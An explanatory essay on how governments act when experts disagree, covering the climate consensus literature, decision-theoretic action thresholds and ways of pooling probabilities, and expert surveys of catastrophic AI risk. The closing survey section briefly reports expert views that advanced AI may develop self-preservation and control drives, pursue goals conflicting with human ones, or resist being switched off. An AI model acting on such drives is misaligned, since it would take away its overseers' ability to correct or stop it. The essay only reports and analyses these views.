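Critics focused on the abstracts that the calculation leaves out. Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus*, point out that when Cook's team re-rated most of Oreskes's sample, they found that only 28 per cent endorsed the consensus. Oreskes had assumed that papers on the effects of warming, or on how to limit it, implicitly accepted its cause. A scientist measuring coral may have no reason to restate the cause of warming in an abstract, so leaving it out is weak evidence of either doubt or agreement. Both teams also reported that almost no abstracts rejected the consensus, which is a more reliable finding.

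Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry (2021) updated the count in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature*. They randomly sampled 3,000 of 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical of human-caused climate change.

All three studies measured agreement about the cause of warming, but not about how much harm it would do or what governments should spend to prevent it. When President Obama tweeted the 97 per cent figure, he added that climate change was "dangerous", which Cook's team had not assessed. The agreement among 97 per cent of papers could be used to support very different policies, as could the agreement among 95 per cent of toxicologists that a sealant might be harmful.

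Climate sensitivity remained uncertain for decades. In 2013 the IPCC gave the same likely range as Charney, 1.5 to 4.5°C, and declined to name a best estimate because different lines of evidence disagreed. It narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021. The uncertainty made it much harder to decide how much to spend, since the same emissions would do far less damage at the bottom of the old range than at the top. But it was a weaker reason for doing nothing. Every climate model, whatever its sensitivity, projects further warming if greenhouse gases keep rising, according to the National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025).

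### Who would have to pay?

Cost is the most obvious difference from ozone. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, notes that five chemical firms in four countries dominated CFC production. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, homes, factories, farms and vehicles in every country, which gives many more groups both a reason to resist controls and the power to block them. Grundmann somewhat exaggerates the contrast when he says that CFC substitutes became available at low cost, since in 1987 the leading ones were neither cheap nor ready. But a government could regulate CFCs without changing how its citizens heated their homes or got to work.

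Greenhouse gases also mix in the atmosphere wherever they come from, so a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. This gives each government a reason to wait for the others. Rowlands thought governments would form a lasting arrangement only if they had scientific consensus, tolerable costs at home and terms that rich and poor countries both considered fair. He argued that by the end of 1991 they had met these conditions for ozone but not for climate. Some industrialised countries already thought they could afford to limit greenhouse gases, while others did not.

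A fair deal was also harder to reach on climate than on ozone. Rowlands describes how developing countries' demands over the ozone treaty grew from 1986 and how richer countries largely met them in 1990, partly with a fund that started at $160 million over three years. This account contradicts Grundmann's claim that developing countries played no role in the treaty. In 2024, rich countries promised to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035 for climate action in poorer ones, and many of the recipients called it inadequate. China now emits more each year than the United States, but it emits less per person and has emitted less over its history, so each country can choose a measure by which the other should do more.

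The Byrd-Hagel vote is good evidence for both explanations. The senators objected to the cost and to the exemption for developing countries, and their resolution did not dispute the science. Canada's experience also supports them. Its government accepted the science and ratified Kyoto in 2002, but emissions rose well above their 1990 level, and Canada withdrew in 2011.

### Organised doubt and party loyalty

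Oreskes and another historian, Erik Conway, offered a different explanation in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), which traced how a few prominent American physicists, with help from industry and conservative think tanks, disputed the evidence on tobacco, acid rain, ozone and then climate. Frederick Seitz, for example, had run a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds before he helped to found the George C. Marshall Institute. In 1989 the institute published a report attributing much of the recent warming to the sun. The physicists and their backers aimed to make the science look unsettled, so that politicians would have an excuse to wait. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory partly as getting ordinary citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science.

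The documents show convincingly that the campaign existed and what its organisers wanted, but they are less informative about how much it delayed policy. Opponents of Kyoto had other arguments. One large advertising campaign in 1997 used the slogan "It's not global and it won't work", which concerns the treaty's fairness and effectiveness. Organised doubt probably mattered more afterwards, when it gave people who disliked the proposed policies a reason to reject the scientific findings.

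Party loyalty also cannot explain the unanimous vote in 1997, because Republicans and Democrats had barely begun to disagree about climate change. In Gallup's polls that year, about half of each party said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans. This later split can help to explain why a bill to cap American emissions passed the House of Representatives in 2009 with eight Republican votes and then failed in the Senate, and why successive presidents have joined and left the Paris Agreement.

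The legal scholar Dan Kahan argued that many people treat their opinion on climate change as a sign of which group they belong to. An individual's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but he may lose friends if it differs from theirs. In a 2012 survey of about 1,500 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that those who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided along cultural lines. If Kahan is right, explaining the evidence better may not bring the two sides together.

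### Does it help to tell people about the consensus?

Cook and others have argued that the public underestimates scientific agreement, and that correcting the mistake would increase support for climate policy. In a poll they cited, 57 per cent of Americans denied or did not know that scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the earth.

The broadest test is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), by Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues. They recruited 10,527 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group read the same statement, plus another saying that 88 per cent agree it is a crisis. A control group read neither.

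The 97 per cent message improved people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 68 per cent of the control group. Their belief that climate change is real and caused by humans rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which would move the same person past about 54 per cent at most. The effect on worry was about as small and might have been zero. The message did not directly increase support for public action, and adding the claim about a crisis made no difference.

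Većkalov and colleagues also found that the messages worked better on right-leaning people and on those with less trust in climate scientists, partly because these people had underestimated the consensus more. This is evidence against the fear that such messages drive the political camps further apart, but it doesn't show that they will change policy.

Supporters of consensus messages reply that the effect is indirect, because people who learn that scientists agree come to believe in the danger and then want action. Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported this pattern among 6,301 Americans in 2019. But researchers in such experiments randomise only the message, so the evidence for the later steps is correlational. The experiments also test the effect of reading a few sentences once, while campaigners hope for the effect of years of repetition. Kahan answered that the public had already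 had years of repetition and that the gap in perceptions had persisted.

Policy can also advance without agreement on the science. Pearce and colleagues give the example of Rick Perry, who did not accept the consensus but promoted wind power as governor of Texas, which became the leading American state for wind power. A voter may support a wind farm for the jobs or the cheap electricity.

### Can more science prolong a dispute?

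Grundmann (2006) concluded in *Ozone and climate* that ambitious policy does not require scientific consensus. Governments took ambitious action on ozone while the science was uncertain, but only modest action on climate despite a large consensus. He put more weight on pressure from leading countries and on the public's expectation that something would happen, which he traced through media coverage. He later added that ozone was a "tame" problem with a recognisable solution, whereas climate change is a "wicked" one that governments can only manage. Nobody proposes to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level, and there is no agreed safe level to use as a target.

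This contradicts Rowlands, who considered consensus necessary, but Grundmann and Rowlands mean different things by consensus. Grundmann means agreement on the cause of the observed ozone decline, which scientists still disputed in 1987, rather than on the chemistry, which they had largely settled. By that standard, climate scientists were also uncertain when governments wrote the 1992 convention, because they had not clearly detected human-caused warming. Knowledge in the two fields was therefore more similar at that stage than his comparison implies, which makes cost a more likely reason for the difference in ambition. His argument is stronger for later years, because the consensus grew much firmer between Kyoto and Paris while governments moved from binding targets for some countries to voluntary targets for all.

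The policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz (2004) went further, arguing in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* that research can prolong a dispute even when scientists do their jobs well. Research on a complicated problem produces so many legitimate findings, from so many disciplines, that people with opposing values can each make a credible case. He called this an "excess of objectivity". For instance, a climate modeller may study how to cut emissions, while a specialist in natural hazards finds that storm losses have grown mainly because more people have built in the path of storms. Both can be right, but their work would lead a government to spend its money differently.

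Sarewitz compared such disputes with the American presidential election of 2000, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida. Expertise in counting votes was not enough to settle the result. The machines had left more than 175,000 ballots uncounted, and a later newspaper recount showed that either candidate could have won, depending on which marks counted as a vote. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing the true total, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the procedure. Sarewitz thought that governments should likewise settle disputes over values by political means before they expect science to help much.

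One of Sarewitz's own examples later tested his argument. In 2004, sceptics could point out that satellites showed less warming in the lower atmosphere than thermometers did at the surface. Sarewitz predicted that resolving the discrepancy would not really solve anything. Researchers soon found errors in the satellite and balloon data, and a US government review declared in 2006 that the global discrepancy had gone. The political dispute continued, as he expected, but sceptics had lost a good argument. This suggests that research can narrow the range of respectable positions even if it cannot determine which of the remaining ones to adopt. His remedy is also difficult to apply, because people often cannot tell how far their values conflict until someone has estimated what a policy would cost and what it would prevent.

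### What the consensus did achieve

Grundmann grants that scientists and the IPCC succeeded in putting climate change on the political agenda. It probably would not have got there without them, since nobody can feel a slow rise in the global average temperature or see what caused it.

The consensus also supported some later laws. In 2008, on the advice of an expert committee, the British government raised its 2050 target from a 60 per cent cut in emissions to 80 per cent, and Parliament passed the law with hardly any opposition. In 2018 the IPCC concluded that holding warming to 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050, and in 2019 Britain adopted a net-zero target for that year. In these cases the targets as well as the warnings came from the science, which makes its influence easier to trace. But the consensus was supporting a policy that had become more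 affordable, because Britain had already replaced much of its coal with gas.

In the United States, expert agreement became a legal basis for regulation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not refuse to regulate them for reasons unrelated to the science. The agency's 2009 endangerment finding relied heavily on assessments by the IPCC and American scientific bodies to conclude that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding allowed the EPA to limit vehicle emissions without a new vote in Congress.

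### The American reversal

The EPA proposed to withdraw the finding in August 2025, partly on the grounds that the science was too uncertain. It relied on a report that the Department of Energy had commissioned from five scientists who reject much of the mainstream view. In September the National Academies replied that the finding was accurate, that the evidence had since grown stronger, and that the harm was "beyond scientific dispute". In January 2026 a federal court ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, including its rules on open meetings and fair balance, according to a timeline by Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme.

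By the time EPA rescinded the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026, it had dropped its challenge to the science. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) argues instead that the Clean Air Act does not allow the agency to regulate vehicles to protect the global climate, and that its rules were futile because they could not materially affect the climate. Harvard EELP's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* suggests that the agency expected its scientific claims to fail in court. President Trump still called climate change "a giant scam" at the announcement, as reported in E&E News' *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*.

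The consensus was thus strong enough to change the agency's argument but not its decision. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, object that the agency still relies on a scientific conclusion, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter. They are partly right. Scientists can estimate how much warming the vehicles cause, but whether that is too little to matter is a value judgement. Almost any single industry or country could make the same argument, and if all of them did, none would cut emissions.

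Twenty-four states have challenged the decision in court. The EPA has also moved against other greenhouse gas rules, but Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* notes that the courts may not accept a complete retreat.

The US government has also left the Paris Agreement, effective 27 January 2026. Earlier that month, Trump ordered withdrawal from the IPCC, the 1992 convention and more than 60 other organisations in a memorandum published in the Federal Register. The United Nations recorded formal notice of withdrawal from the convention on 27 February, to take effect a year later. The IPCC replied that participation had always been voluntary and that work on its next reports was continuing. The magazine Resources observed that no other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement.

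## What does decision theory say about acting while experts disagree?

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, whether a government should act depends on how probable the harm is, how bad it would be, how much of it a measure would prevent, and what expense or harm the measure itself would cause. No fixed percentage of experts has to agree first. A government can therefore have good reason to act against a danger that most experts think unlikely, or to tolerate one they think real if the remedy would be worse than the harm.

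### The action threshold

Suppose water companies have sealed the mains of one city. If the sealant damages kidneys, the illness will cost the city a loss, L, of £200 million. Stripping the mains would cost C, or £1 million. It would prevent a share of the loss, r, which is a half because the sealant in pipes under private houses would remain. If p is the probability that the sealant is harmful, stripping prevents an expected loss of p × rL. It is worth its cost when

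p × rL > C, which means p > C/(rL).

With these figures the action threshold is 1/(0.5 × 200), or 1 per cent. The health ministry should strip the mains even if it is 98 per cent sure that the sealant is harmless. If stripping cost £30 million, the threshold would be 30 per cent. Cheap substitutes lowered the threshold for banning CFC sprays in the same way, and the expense of replacing coal raised the threshold for acting on climate change.

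The formula treats a 1 per cent chance of losing £200 million as being as bad as a certain loss of £2 million. Many people would pay more than £2 million to remove that risk. If the ministry counts the large loss as three times as bad as its monetary value, the threshold falls to a third of 1 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models how much a benevolent planner would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe, found its results extremely sensitive to how much humanity dislikes risk.

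### Combining the experts' probabilities

The ministry asks 100 toxicologists to estimate p. Seventy say 0.1 per cent and thirty say 20 per cent. The ministry can combine their answers into one number in several ways, and what it does about the mains depends on which it chooses.

| Rule | Combined probability | Strip the mains? | How many of the 100 must say 20% to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
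| Mean | 6.07% | Yes | 5 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.52% | No | 42 |
| Median | 0.1% | No | 50 |

The mean is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 20. The median is the middle answer when the ministry lines them up in order. For the geometric mean, the ministry first converts each probability into odds, so that 0.1 per cent becomes 1 to 999 and 20 per cent becomes 1 to 4. It then multiplies the hundred odds together and takes the hundredth root:

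(1/999)^0.7 × (1/4)^0.3 ≈ 0.0052, or a probability of about 0.5 per cent.

The mean is the right rule if one camp is correct and the ministry cannot tell which. The ministry should then give the 20 per cent estimate a weight of 30 per cent, because that is the chance that it is correct. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, considers someone who hears 1 per cent from one expert and 10 per cent from another and does not know which to trust. The mean of the two estimates is 5.5 per cent, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2 per cent.

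One argument for the geometric mean, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, is that it gives more weight to differences between very low estimates. An expert needs far more evidence to justify an estimate of 0.001 per cent than one of 0.1 per cent, but the difference hardly affects an arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds also comes out the same whether the estimates are updated on new evidence before or after they are combined. Suppose a study of rats produces a result that is twice as likely if the sealant is harmful as if it is not. Every toxicologist should double his odds, which doubles the geometric mean too. With the arithmetic mean, the order changes the answer. If the ministry doubles the odds of its 6.07 per cent, it gets 11.4 per cent, but if the toxicologists update first and the ministry then averages their answers, it gets 10.1 per cent. A defender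 of the arithmetic mean can reply that the ministry should also give more weight to the toxicologists who had thought such a result more likely, which restores the 11.4 per cent.

The median protects the ministry from people who exaggerate. The thirty alarmed toxicologists could raise their answer to 99 per cent without changing the median. But that would be a serious fault if they had found something new, because the ministry would ignore any minority, however well informed, until it made up half the panel.

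The best rule depends on why the experts disagree. Here their answers form two tight clusters 200-fold apart, which looks more like a split between rival theories than a hundred slightly different readings of the evidence, so the mean seems the better choice. The case for the geometric mean would be stronger if the answers had been scattered evenly between the two extremes.

### Why experts are not independent votes

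None of these rules considers where the experts got their evidence. Suppose two toxicologists both start by giving the sealant a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, then read a study whose result is five times as likely if the sealant is harmful as if it is not. Each now puts the chance at 4.8 per cent. If they read different studies, somebody who knew both results would multiply the odds by five twice and get 20 per cent. The answer is still 4.8 per cent if they read the same study. Their individual estimates are the same in both cases, so all three rules give 4.8 per cent either way.

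Forecasting researchers sometimes "extremize" an average forecast, moving it further from the starting probability to allow for evidence that each forecaster holds separately. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows that this adjustment should shrink as forecasters share more of their information, because the group then has less separate evidence to combine. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters, people with unusually good records, often needs little or no adjustment, because each member has already used nearly everything the others know.

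Shared evidence can also reverse the ministry's decision. Suppose the seventy sceptics all rely on one reassuring study and the thirty others on one alarming study. The ministry might then count each camp as one opinion. The mean and the median both become 10.05 per cent, and the geometric mean of the odds becomes 1.6 per cent, so all three rules now favour stripping the mains. Counting the camps equally is crude, since one study may be much better than the other, but it is no cruder than giving the sceptics' study more weight because more experts rely on it.

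### Acting now or waiting

Suppose that a two-year study will settle whether the sealant is harmful. If it is harmless, a ministry that waits saves £1 million. If it is harmful, there is a probability, q, that the residents' kidneys will be beyond saving before the study ends, so that stripping the mains would achieve nothing. Otherwise the ministry can still strip them and prevent half the loss. The expected costs are:

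Act now: C + p(1 − r)L

Wait: p[qL + (1 − q)(C + (1 − r)L)]

Both include the part of the loss that stripping could never prevent. After subtracting it from each, the ministry should act now when

C < p[q × rL + (1 − q)C].

The first term in the brackets is the loss that stripping now would prevent but waiting would not. The second is the stripping cost that the ministry would have to pay later anyway.

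With p at 6.07 per cent and q at 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.0607 × (20 + 0.8), or £1.26 million. This is more than the £1 million cost, so the ministry should act. With q at 0.1, the right-hand side falls to 0.0607 × (10 + 0.9), or £0.66 million, so the ministry should wait. The break-even value of q is about 0.16.

The chance to wait therefore raises the action threshold from 1 per cent to 4.8 per cent when q is 0.2, and to 9.2 per cent when q is 0.1. If the government averages the 100 toxicologists' estimates, 24 of them would have to be alarmed in the first case and 46 in the second, instead of five. Even when experts agree about a hazard, disagreement over how fast it develops can leave a government as unsure what to do as disagreement over whether it exists.

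The calculation overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that the study will give a clear answer. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that decisive information about AI may arrive only after intervention has become more costly or less effective, and that regulators may have to decide with less conclusive information.

### Which choice is irreversible?

In the classic account of this problem, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to clear-cutting. If the authorities preserve it and later learn that people value it little, they can still sell the timber. If they cut it down and later learn that people value it highly, the information is useless. They should therefore subtract something from the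 expected benefits of logging for the options they would lose. Economists call this amount quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

This argument supports whichever choice keeps more options open, which may not be the precautionary one. Leaving a harmful sealant in the mains is irreversible if it ruins people's kidneys, but stripping the mains is also irreversible because the ministry cannot get its £1 million back. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, made the same point about climate policy. A country that cuts emissions spends capital it cannot recover and may build nuclear plants with lasting hazards. He cited Fisher's own remark that we cannot tell from irreversibility alone whether to invest in controlling emissions sooner or later. Sunstein nevertheless thought that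 the likely irreversible losses from climate change justified greater investment in cutting emissions.

A measure is worth taking at a lower probability of harm if the government can call it off later. Suppose the ministry could recover half the cost of stripping if the study cleared the sealant, perhaps because the contractor does the work in stages. With q at 0.1, acting now would then cost an expected £0.53 million instead of £1 million. That is less than the £0.66 million expected cost of waiting, so the ministry should start work, whereas before it did better to wait.

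Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that the 1974 article assumed information arrives with time whether or not development goes ahead. Whether information arrives often depends on that decision. If researchers can learn about the sealant only by following people who drink the treated water, stripping the sealant from the mains would end the study.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm, such as an AI developer, that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, but can never scale back down. The firm cares less than society does about the harm, or gains more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that a regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator resets as information arrives. If the technology has a finite number of possible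 levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy with this worst-case result that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

This result is strong because the regulator does not need to know what the firm knows or exactly what the firm wants, though the regulator must observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap. In the model, the regulator and the firm start with the same probability that the technology is dangerous. A regulator whose advisers put that probability at 0.1 per cent and 20 per cent would still have to choose a number before setting the cap.

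### Should experts allow for the cost of being wrong?

In the calculations so far, experts supply the probability and officials supply the values. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, denied that scientists could leave the values to officials. He argued that no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

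Scientists could reply that they only report probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. This inference seems hasty, since someone can be 5 per cent confident of something without accepting any hypothesis about their own confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

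Heather Douglas gave a more convincing reason, which is that scientists have to make judgements long before anyone calculates a probability. Her *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and looked for tumours on slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling every doubtful slide a tumour will make dioxin look more dangerous and encourage needless regulation, while calling them all healthy will encourage rules that are too weak. An industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s helped to weaken Maine's water-quality standards.

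Douglas compared this with how other professions treat error. Emergency rooms admit many people with harmless chest pain to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack, and courts free some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. She thought scientists should likewise consider the consequences of their mistakes and discuss their choices openly.

This openness is essential because a ministry may otherwise count the same harm twice. Suppose a toxicologist thinks there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the sealant is harmful, but reports 2 per cent because missing a real danger would be terrible. The ministry multiplies his 2 per cent by a loss that already includes the harm he feared, and strips the mains even though his real estimate was below the threshold for doing so. He would do better to report 0.5 per cent and say how much higher it would be if he read the doubtful slides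 the other way.

### Precaution without probabilities

When nobody can give a meaningful probability, one rule is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, it is too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Following maximin means choosing the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

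The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin for a narrower set of cases, in which the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the decision-makers care little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. He thought climate change arguably qualified. The sealant probably does not, even if we ignore the toxicologists' numbers, because stripping the mains would still leave the city with a possible loss of £100 million, which is hardly an acceptable guaranteed minimum.

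Steel objected in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions make the decision easy. Almost any sensible rule would recommend a measure that sacrifices little and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so cases that satisfy the conditions do not help us choose a rule for harder ones. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) questions the emphasis on unknown probabilities. It argues that precaution is better justified by giving extra weight to bad outcomes, which we can do even when we know their exact probabilities.

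Daniel Steel's own version of the precautionary principle is more flexible. Officials first rule out any decision rule that would let scientific uncertainty delay action indefinitely. They then specify how serious a harm must be, and how strong the evidence for it, to justify a given measure. The measure must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A measure is consistent if the rule that justifies it does not also condemn it. Efficiency means that officials prefer the cheapest of the consistent measures.

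The consistency test is a reply to Sunstein's objection that precautions create risks of their own. A rule to remove anything for which there is some evidence of serious harm would require the ministry to strip the mains, but if the bare pipes shed lead, the same rule would forbid exposing them. Steel would have the ministry look for another rule, perhaps one that requires stronger evidence, that supports stripping the mains without also forbidding it. If there is no such rule, precaution cannot justify stripping them.

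The threshold formula can easily account for Sunstein's objection too. If the ministry expects the exposed lead to cause £3 million of illness, it should add that to the cost, and the threshold rises from 1 to 4 per cent. If it expects £6 million, the threshold is 7 per cent, and even the mean of 6.07 per cent no longer justifies stripping. Remembering to include the lead is harder. Sunstein thought people overlook such risks because they mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and focus on the danger that comes most readily to mind.

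Sunstein was less hostile to precaution against disaster. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he accepted special precautions against worst cases and against irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) answers opponents of AI regulation who cite him by pointing to his concession that a large margin of safety makes sense in such cases. One opponent it quotes, McGinnis, argues that regulating AI for existential risks would obstruct progress that brings extraordinary benefits. The calculation should also include those lost benefits, on the same side as the lead.

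### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If the sealant could cause a loss of £200 trillion, the ministry should spend its £1 million on a chance of one in a hundred million. A large enough loss would justify any expense, however unlikely the loss is, as long as it is possible. Philosophers call this willingness to stake everything on tiny probabilities "fanaticism", and many take it as a sign that something is wrong with simply multiplying probabilities by losses.

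According to Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to warrant precaution. This requirement excludes far-fetched threats, but someone has to decide which threats are realistic, and experts who disagree about a danger will often disagree about that as well. Steel adds that a minimum standard of evidence cannot settle a choice when the precaution's own risks also meet that standard.

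A better reason for suspicion is that nobody can estimate such small chances, or be sure whether a measure will raise or lower them. A programme meant to prevent a one-in-a-hundred-million catastrophe might make one slightly more likely, in some way nobody has considered. The share r would then be negative, and the larger the potential loss, the more expected harm the programme would do.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that appeals to catastrophic tail risks can be used to justify almost any level of precautionary spending. It recommends measures that are useful in many possible futures, such as investments in technical talent and better ways of evaluating AI systems, which would be worthwhile even if transformative AI came late. This advice is sensible where such measures exist, but it does not help a government decide whether to adopt an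 expensive measure that would be wasted if the danger turned out not to be real.

The sealant's 1 per cent threshold does not raise this problem, since people routinely insure their houses against fires with a lower annual probability. But averaging experts' estimates can lift a very small probability above the threshold. If 99 toxicologists put the probability that the sealant is deadly at 0.1 per cent and one is certain that it is, the mean is 1.1 per cent, just enough to justify stripping the mains. The ministry should find out why that one toxicologist is certain before it starts the work.

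## How far do experts agree about catastrophic AI risk?

Most experts who answer surveys agree that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and that researchers should worry about it, but they disagree widely about how likely one is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites two computer scientists at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun has put it below 1 per cent.

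*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for producing such numbers. Each one reflects somebody's judgement of how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond. The health ministry with the suspect sealant could ask its toxicologists about one substance and one organ, whereas catastrophic AI risk covers mass death, lasting loss of human control and extinction, and researchers have asked about different parts of it.

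### The newest measurements

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is harder to count, such as the global collapse of democracy.

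If companies and governments carried on as they were, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. If they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, that probability fell to 12 per cent, and the probability for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones fell by 8 points to 9 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

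These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the financial threshold for a catastrophe is low. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. The experts gave even exposure to toxic content a probability above 5 per cent with precautions in place, although one wrote that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself within five years. People asked to divide 100 points among five boxes often put a few in each, which may explain some of that probability.

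The study's 95 per cent interval of 17 to 26 per cent for dangerous capabilities shows how precisely it estimated the average, not how far the experts differed. They differed most over how likely catastrophe was, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as AI pursuing its own goals. They agreed more about who should act. For most of the risks, the median answer made the developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible, and at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of that median.

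The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs monthly surveys of a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, or LEAP, 2025). In the second round, 277 experts responded (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Of these, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry.

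In May and June 2026 the panel considered a much larger, AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity, or some 800 million people, die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

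| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same panel thought smaller harms much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. The two groups therefore agree that serious harm is more likely than not. In the rapid scenario, the experts attributed about two-thirds of the century's total risk of global catastrophe to AI.

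Field asked about beliefs instead of probabilities. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) took part. Roughly two-thirds of the participants were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% |
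| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% |
| "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 42% |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists. Of the respondents, 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and 43 per cent thought people generally overstate the risk. Since these figures add up to 120 per cent, at least about a fifth of respondents must have held both views. The two views are consistent, but a campaigner who quotes only the 77 per cent is exaggerating the agreement, much like one who quotes the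 95 per cent of toxicologists to support stripping the mains.

### Earlier surveys, and why the numbers do not share a scale

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and 38 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent.

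| Study | Harm | Deadline | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Business as usual | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress | Median of 2% or 10% |
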